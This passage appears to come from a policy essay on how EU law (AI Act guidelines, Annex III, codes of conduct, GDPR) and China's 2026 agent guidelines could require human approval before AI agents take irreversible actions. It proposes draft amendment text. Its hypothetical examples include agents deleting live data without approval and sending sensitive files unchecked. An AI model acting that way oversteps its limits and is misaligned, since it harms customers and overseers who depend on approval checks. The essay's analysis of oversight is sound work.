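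Guidelines are simpler to adopt. Article 96 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, but no deadline for the guidelines on these articles. The Commission could use them to settle whether oversight has to match the risk of the system as a whole or of each thing it does, and whether a deployer must use an approval step that the provider only recommends. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents in early 2026, though the Commission's May draft on classification does discuss agents.

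A court may disagree with the guidelines, but under the amended Article 99, member states must take them into account when they lay down and enforce penalties. A provider that let its agent send sensitive files unchecked, against clear guidance, would find it harder to argue that the law was vague.

#### Changing the high-risk class

The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III under two conditions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* reproduces. The new use must belong to an area already on the list, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the existing uses. The Commission could perhaps add agents that block people's bank accounts, since access to essential services is one of the areas. It could not add the deletion of a company's data as such, because no area covers that.

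The European Parliament and the member states each have three months to veto such a change, and either can extend the period by another three. Under Article 97, the power to make these changes dates from August 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date on which Article 7 applies. A change made before then would be open to legal challenge.

Adding to the list would also be a clumsy way to require approval for one action. It would bring the whole system into the class, with all the required documentation and testing, and the provider would still be free under Article 14 to decide which actions need a person's approval.

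The Commission can also use its power over the exceptions in Article 6(3) to take systems out of the class. It may add a condition that does this if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. In theory, it could exempt systems in which a person approves every consequential action, which would reward approval much as South Korea's guidelines do. This seems unlikely, because the Commission's own draft rejects the idea that human involvement changes a system's class. Such an exemption wouldn't help the bank either, because systems that profile people stay in the class regardless. Deleting an exception would bring some systems back into the class, but only those whose uses are already listed.

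### Voluntary codes and data protection lists

For agents outside the high-risk class, the AI Act provides for voluntary codes of conduct. *Article 95*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. Those requirements include Article 14. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter X* also lets deployers take part, so both the furniture shop and the company that sold it the agent could sign a code.

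A code for maintenance agents might require signatories to block any command that deletes live data until an administrator approves it, unless the firm has a recent, tested backup. A firm that never signed the code would have no duty under it, and a signatory that switched the block off would not breach the AI Act. The code would have more effect if insurers or large customers wrote it into their contracts, but the duty would then come from the contract.

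Codes of conduct under Article 40 of the GDPR have more force. A trade association drafts the code, a data protection authority approves it, and an accredited body monitors the members and can suspend those that break it. Following an approved code helps a firm show that it meets its duties on risk and security. A banking association could, for example, agree on which e-mails containing customers' files need a person's approval. If a bank then sent most of these files unchecked to addresses its customers had confirmed, it could cite a rule that the data protection authority had approved.

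Under Article 35(4), each national data protection authority also publishes a list of the kinds of processing that always need an impact assessment. An authority could add the use of agents that can send personal data outside the organisation without a person's approval. Firms could avoid that entry by requiring approval, which might persuade many to require it. But the others would only have to carry out an assessment, and might conclude from it that technical limits were enough.

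None of these instruments could require the furniture shop to approve the deletion of its delivery zones. Standards, specifications and guidelines set out how to fulfil duties that the AI Act already imposes, and GDPR codes do the same for data protection, but the shop has no such duty for this action. The Commission couldn't use its delegated powers to create one, because the EU treaties let it change only the non-essential parts of a law. A new obligation on every firm that uses an agent would be essential by any reasonable measure. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could create it.

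### China's three kinds of decision

China already has official guidelines specifically on agents, issued on 8 May 2026 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other central authorities, according to the government's website, gov.cn. The guidelines define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. In a question-and-answer session translated by Sinocism, an official from the Cyberspace Administration said the reasons for the guidelines included leaks of private information and unauthorised actions.

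According to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026), the guidelines distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that the agent makes with the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent makes autonomously. This is closer to action-tiered approval than anything in the EU's AI Act, because one agent could face all three kinds in a single session. The bank might reserve loan refusals for its staff, let the agent make payments once someone has authorised them, and let it write the complaint summaries on its own.

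The kind of firm matters as well as the kind of decision. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. It also reports that users must keep the final say and be able to see what the agent does. The user of a shopping app is the person whose money is at stake, but in a bank the user is an employee. Requiring the user's authorisation there gives the loan applicant no say and doesn't require approval from an independent colleague.

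The document is titled "Implementation Opinions" in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, although City News Service calls it a set of regulations. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) also describes "high-level opinions" that prepare the way for regulation. In China, such opinions set a direction for ministries and local governments. An authority would normally need a law, a regulation or a mandatory standard to punish a company. The three kinds of decision are therefore official policy, but a firm does not yet break a binding rule merely by letting its agent make a decision reserved for users.

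Singapore issued a framework for agents a few months earlier. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one, which sets priorities for 19 areas of use, including banking. Singapore calls its document a model framework, which suggests it is guidance for companies rather than a statutory duty.

### What an amendment would have to say

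The EU can write a rule about a particular act into the AI Act, whatever the class of the system, as it did in July 2026 when it adopted amendments banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaches it by selling a system meant for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaches it only by using a system in order to make such images.

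A rule on approval could divide the work in a similar way. The provider of an agent that can delete live data or release software would have to build in a block that the agent can't bypass. The deployer would have to keep the block on and find a competent person to answer it. The deployer's part might read:

> A deployer shall ensure that an AI system does not take any of the following actions until a natural person with the necessary competence and authority has approved it: (a) deleting data on which people outside the deployer's organisation depend, unless the deployer can promptly restore the data; (b) releasing changed software into a service on which such people depend; (c) any other irreversible action likely to cause such people comparable harm.

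Point (a) covers what makes a deletion dangerous, which is the lack of a recent backup. Software can check for a backup more easily than it can judge how much a table matters. Firms would also have a reason to keep good backups, because they could then let the agent delete things freely. Point (c) is a backstop against renaming. The article would also have to require that linked deletions be counted together.

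Point (b) would cause the most trouble, because some firms release software dozens of times a day and most of the changes are harmless. The legislature could expressly allow advance approval of routine changes, which DORA leaves unclear. It could also allow later approval in an emergency, for example within a day. This emergency exception makes sense for repairing a broken payment system but hardly ever for a permanent deletion.

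The draft deliberately leaves out losses that fall only on the deployer. If the furniture shop's agent deletes the owner's notes on next year's sofa colours, the owner bears the loss and has good reason to be more careful next time. A duty to protect a business from its own software would also fit badly with the AI Act's purpose. The delivery zones are harder to decide. Customers depend on them, but a late sofa is a small harm, so the legislature might want a threshold of seriousness in points (a) and (b). Such a threshold would bring back some of the argument about stakes that a list of acts is supposed to avoid.

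A small shop may also have only one person who understands its computers. If the law required an independent approver, as DORA does for banks, the shop would have to hire someone or stop using the agent for this work. Accepting the owner's approval would be more realistic, though the owner might approve commands without understanding them. The provider could help by showing the owner what the command would delete and whether a backup exists.

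Finally, the legislature would have to attach a penalty to skipping an approval. Article 99 lists the provisions whose breach can lead to the Act's standard fines, and in July the European Union added the duties of companies that supply other providers. Without a similar addition for approvals, each member state would decide the fine.
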